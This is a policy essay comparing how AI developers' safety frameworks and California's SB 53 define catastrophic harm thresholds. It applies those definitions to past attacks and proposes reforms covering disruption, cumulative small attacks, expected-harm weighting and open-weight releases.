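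Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't define catastrophic risk with a number. It describes it as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic covers SB 53 and cyberattacks in a separate compliance framework.

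Companies that follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI assess four risks (CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. The code does not include a casualty figure.

| Framework or law | Deaths, injuries or losses | From one incident? | Attacker or assistance named |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not specified | Novices making known weapons, experts making new ones, automated cyberattacks |
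| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion | Yes | The same, plus small organizations attacking computer systems |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No figure | Not specified | People with basic technical training, well-resourced teams |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property | Yes | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons, models acting without human oversight |
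| EU code of practice | No figure | Not specified | "Malicious actors" |

Google DeepMind and Meta describe attackers by skill and resources in the policies that Zhang surveyed in April. The Paypers reported in November that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027.

Uplift thresholds for cyberattacks depend less on the attacker's aim than those for biological and chemical weapons. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it helps novices create known threats. It meets the "High" threshold for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks to running them at scale. That would help a spy, an extortionist or a saboteur, so applying the threshold doesn't require guessing which of them will use the model. In September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to meet the higher "Critical" threshold, because it could find and exploit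 unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

### Applying the thresholds to past attacks

The next table applies three of these definitions to past attacks and one invented campaign. It tests only the size of the harm. AI did not cause these events, so none of them would have triggered a framework or a law.

The campaign uses ICCT's count of 151 Russia-linked sabotage incidents in Europe over four years, with an invented cost of $10 million each.

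| Event | Harm | California's SB 53 | Frontier Governance Framework's figures | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRA bomb in Manchester, 1996 | No deaths, many injured, about £1 billion ($1.5 billion) of damage | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rajneeshee food poisoning, 1984 | No deaths, 751 ill, 45 in hospital | Depends on what counts as serious injury | No | No |
| Tokyo sarin attack, 1995 | 12 or 13 deaths, more than 5,500 injured | Almost certainly | No | Probably not |
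| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | No reported deaths, about £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) in losses | Depends on what counts as loss of property | Probably | No |
| 151 acts of sabotage | $1.5 billion in total | No | No | No |

The money criterion covers the Manchester bomb, even though the bombers gave a warning and killed nobody, so harm thresholds can include disruption. But SB 53 counts damage to property or loss of property, and most of the cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack came from cars that the company didn't make and parts that its suppliers didn't sell, so a lawyer could argue that no property was damaged or lost.

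Whether the Rajneeshee poisoning meets the threshold depends on a different definition, that of serious injury. The attack falls six short of the 51 injured people the law requires if only those who went to hospital count, but exceeds the threshold many times over if everyone who fell ill does. It also matters whether poisonings at several restaurants count as one incident.

The Tokyo attack meets the Californian definition if at least 39 of the thousands injured were seriously hurt, but it doesn't meet the 50-death threshold in OpenAI's newer framework. To meet the threshold in OpenAI's older framework, thousands of the injured would have to count as gravely injured. That threshold is very high for terrorism, because only the September 11 attacks killed thousands of people in the records up to 2007.

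The sabotage campaign meets none of the definitions. Its total cost is about the same as the Manchester bomb's, but each incident would have to cost more than 100 times as much to count by itself.

Sorting past attacks by their results also hides the role of luck. The Real IRA gave warnings before it bombed both Banbridge and Omagh. The harm in Banbridge was too small to meet any of the three definitions, but the harm in Omagh would probably meet California's. An assessor who considered only the bombers' intentions would have excluded both. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and a failed warning is foreseeable. On that reading, the law as written can cover a restrained attacker whose plan could easily go wrong.

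### A separate threshold for disruption

One reform would be to give disruption its own threshold, so that a developer had to act if its model greatly helped people shut down essential services, whether or not anyone was likely to die. Fishman (2026) argues in *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism* that many groups "endeavor to calibrate" their violence, and that some may use biology to disrupt society instead of destroying it. He therefore wants AI companies to consider threats to farming as well as to people. Fishman used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now runs strategy for a company that sells safety tools to AI developers, an interest he declares.

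A disruption threshold would need a unit, such as person-days without a service. If 500,000 people lost electricity for two days, that would be a million person-days. But losing a hospital for a day is worse than losing an online shop, so someone would have to decide which services count and how much weight to give each.

Developers have a poor record of drawing such lines clearly. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and "serious disruption" could easily be used in the same way.

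OpenAI also says it keeps its bar high so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. Each new category needs its own experts and tests, and the people best able to design those tests may already be working on pandemics. The framework includes a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same attacker could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Many disruptive attacks would fail that test. For example, a sponsor can pay a stranger to burn down a warehouse without using a chatbot.

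That criterion answers part of the objection about diverting effort. A disruption threshold that covered only net-new harm would exclude the warehouse fire but include a model that let five amateurs stop a country's hospitals from sharing test results. Developers wouldn't have to investigate every way of causing disruption, only those their models made much easier.

A framework can drop a harm that doesn't meet its criteria for severe harm. OpenAI gave this reason for removing persuasion from its 2025 Preparedness Framework. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and noted that the first version had a threshold for content persuasive enough to get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The framework OpenAI later wrote to comply with the law includes a related category, harmful manipulation, but the company calls its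 approach exploratory and expects to rely mostly on monitoring after release.

California could get much of the benefit of a new threshold by replacing "damage to, or loss of, property" with "economic loss" in its existing one. The Jaguar Land Rover attack would then clearly meet the $1 billion minimum, which would exclude minor incidents, and lawmakers wouldn't have to invent a unit. The revised threshold would still leave out harm that is hard to price, such as weeks of delayed surgery, so health care probably needs its own measure.

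### Counting harm from many small attacks

Rules about a single incident are suited to assessing an attacker who wants one enormous event. An attacker who wants deniability has a reason to prefer many small events, because each is less likely to provoke retaliation. OpenAI's older framework has the same bias, even though it doesn't mention single incidents. It tracks a harm only if the harm is felt immediately or is impossible to remedy, and a four-year series of fires meets neither condition.

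The obvious difficulty is deciding which attacks belong together. If investigators had to prove that one sponsor was behind 151 fires, the attackers who hid best would be the least likely to count. But a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have to solve any crimes. It has to forecast how much harm the model would add, whoever causes it:

Added harm per year = (attacks with the model − attacks without it) × average loss per attack

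Suppose a model would raise the number of successful extortion attacks on companies from 250 a year to 400, at an average loss of $8 million. The 150 extra attacks would add $1.2 billion a year in losses, although the average attack would cost less than a hundredth of the Californian threshold.

A stronger objection is that almost any small harm adds up to a large total if it is repeated often enough. If two million people each lost $600 to scams written with the same model, the total would also be $1.2 billion. A threshold that treats scams like a chemical attack would soon apply to every popular model, so it would no longer help anyone decide which models need special precautions. Regulators could count only attacks that injure people or interrupt essential services. That would exclude some large losses, including many thefts, but keep the threshold tied to the harms it was meant to catch.

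The result also depends on what "without it" means. If developers compare each release with the one before, every step can look harmless, but ten releases that each add 10% to the number of attacks raise it by 159% (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023 for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues warn that several developers instead measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry.

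Fixing the date also has a drawback, because more models will exceed the threshold as time passes, including some whose help anyone can already get elsewhere. A developer could compare a model with the tools available at the fixed date to decide whether it needs safeguards, and with the tools available now to decide whether withholding it would prevent any harm.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks is a precedent for cumulative counting. OpenAI describes the risk behind it as a growing volume of existing attacks, none of which has to be catastrophic. Extending that reasoning to sabotage would be a smaller step than it seems.

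### Weighting severity by likelihood

Harm thresholds mostly ask how bad an attack could be. An alternative is to ask how much harm a developer should expect, by multiplying the size of the harm by the chance that the model adds:

Added chance per year × harm ≤ limit

With an invented limit of $100 million a year, the acceptable chances would be:

| Harm if the attack succeeds | Highest acceptable added chance per year |
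|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $100 billion | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | 0.01% |

This is close to Stelling and colleagues' recommendation that developers state the most risk they will accept in terms of both probability and severity. It deals with the attacker's aim better than the other reforms because it takes into account how many restrained and maximizing attackers there are and what each kind is likely to do.

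Companies have started to move this way. OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic recommends that developers show their models will not make small teams "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. Neither framework states the acceptable risk as a number, so an outsider can't check whether a model exceeds it.

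The main problem is that the probabilities are so uncertain. Righetti's two estimates of how many people would attempt an epidemic put the annual loss from his hypothetical AI model at either $100 billion or about $3.5 billion. Both losses are far above a limit of $100 million, but only the higher one exceeds a limit of $10 billion. Under the $10 billion limit, a company eager to release its model would have a reason to believe the lower estimate.

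Requiring companies to use the top of the range would be too strict. The top of Righetti's range for expected deaths with AI's help is more than 20 times his central estimate, and a rule based on such figures might never allow a release. The average of the whole distribution is a better basis because it gives weight to extreme outcomes without assuming they will happen. Companies should publish the assumptions behind this average, especially how many attackers they expect and what those attackers want, and let outsiders challenge those assumptions. Anthropic already plans to have outside experts review some of its risk reports.

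Even with perfect estimates, the expected harm formula treats a guaranteed loss of $100 million as equal to a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $1 trillion. A society can recover from losing $100 million every year, but it might not recover from losing $1 trillion. This is a good reason to keep a separate limit on the very worst outcomes and use expected harm for less severe ones.

Weighting by likelihood would not necessarily draw attention away from pandemics. In the earlier example of 100 attackers, the two who wanted mass death accounted for about 65% of the added loss, so a developer that divided its effort in proportion to expected harm would still devote most of it to them.

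### Lower tiers with lighter safeguards

Developers could also respond to smaller harms with less restrictive measures. A model that might help start an epidemic may justify blocking whole subjects, while one that might help someone disrupt a factory for a week could justify keeping records, checking the identity of customers who want the riskiest tools, and having staff review suspicious accounts.

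OpenAI's newer framework already has three tiers for cyberattacks, but the lowest is very broad. It includes both models that offer no more than public sources do and models that give "material technical assistance" to attacks in progress. Its examples range from generic questions to coordinated campaigns against several organizations and advice that helps a campaign last longer. An attacker seeking disruption and deniability would want that technical assistance. OpenAI could split this tier in two without changing the higher tiers.

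Lighter safeguards matter because nearly everyone they affect will be innocent. Suppose that a service has ten million users, ten of them planning a disruptive attack, and that its monitoring software flags 90% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag nine attackers and about 10,000 other people. If the company closed every flagged account, thousands of engineers, students and security researchers would lose access. If its staff instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each account, the work would take about 2,500 hours, and most of the people reviewed might never notice.

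Review has drawbacks too. Staff would read the private conversations of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong, and they would miss some of the nine. Anthropic's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons include exemptions for trusted users, and similar exemptions would help people who protect networks for a living. Such exemptions tend to favour people at large institutions, since independent researchers may find it harder to prove they can be trusted.

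More tiers also mean more lines to define and more tests to run before each release. As models improve, nearly all new ones may cross the lowest line. The lowest tier would still be useful because its safeguards would become the normal ones. Quick tests would be enough at this level, since expensive trials would only confirm what everyone expected.

Developers may have a legal reason to avoid setting these thresholds themselves. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to act at $50 million of expected disruption than a promise to act "as appropriate". The fine is small for a large developer, but the embarrassment of a violation could be significant.

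It would therefore make sense for lawmakers to set the amounts of harm and for companies to work out which test results correspond to them. Companies can update those test results much faster than a legislature could. Anthropic, for example, put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. But companies could also use updates to relax their rules. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification, so companies should publish a reason for every change to a threshold.

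### Do usage policies already cover smaller harms?

Developers can reply that these changes are unnecessary because their frameworks were never meant to cover everything. OpenAI notes that its other safety measures deal with many harms below the threshold for severe harm. Anthropic likewise leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society.

For models that a company runs on its own servers, this is a fairly good reply. A usage policy can forbid extortion or sabotage of any size, so nobody has to calculate whether an attack would cost $1 billion. Monitoring also gives evidence about users' aims, which capability tests don't. Two users may need the same technical help, but their conversations can show that one asked how to make sure a building is empty and the other asked when it will be fullest.

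A usage policy restricts what users may do, but it sets no threshold at which the developer must act before release. It doesn't commit the developer to test for disruption, or to hold a model back or strengthen its safeguards if the results are bad. Monitoring can also miss someone who asks a few questions about a single act of sabotage and never returns.

The reply is much weaker for open-weight models because, as Zhang points out, their developers can't monitor or restrict them once people have downloaded them. The licence may still include a usage policy, but an attacker willing to break the law against arson won't be deterred by it.

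Restrained attackers may find open models especially useful. Fishman argues that these models are good enough for many terrorist purposes even when less capable than the best closed ones. He expects the ability to hit chosen targets to matter more in such attacks than the ability to cause catastrophic destruction. A model could therefore fall well short of the thresholds for mass-casualty weapons and still give a restrained attacker most of what they need.

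Fishman argues that companies that host open models for customers should build teams to track abuse, and that Congress should make clear that deliberately adapting a model for violence counts as evidence of premeditation. He accepts that hosting companies can't stop people who run models on their own machines. Tougher penalties are limited too, because they deter only attackers who expect to be identified.

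For an open-weight model, the lighter safeguards have to come before release, and there are few of them. One option is a lower uplift threshold that requires the developer to test for disruption and to offer the model only through its own servers for a few months before release. The developer could watch for misuse during that time and then decide whether to publish the weights. Finding none would be weak evidence of safety, because careful attackers might wait for the weights, but if the developer found alarming misuse, it could still withhold them.

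The delay would mostly affect legitimate users, including researchers who need the weights to study how the model works and small companies that can't send their data to someone else's servers. It would achieve nothing if an equally useful model was already available to download. The requirement should therefore apply only to models that offer substantially more help than existing open models, or than the open models available on a fixed earlier date. The second comparison would keep a series of small increases from avoiding the requirement.

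Voluntary thresholds would still miss many of the relevant models. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing about the attackers they have in mind. Better thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic would do little to stop a saboteur who downloads a model from a company without thresholds.
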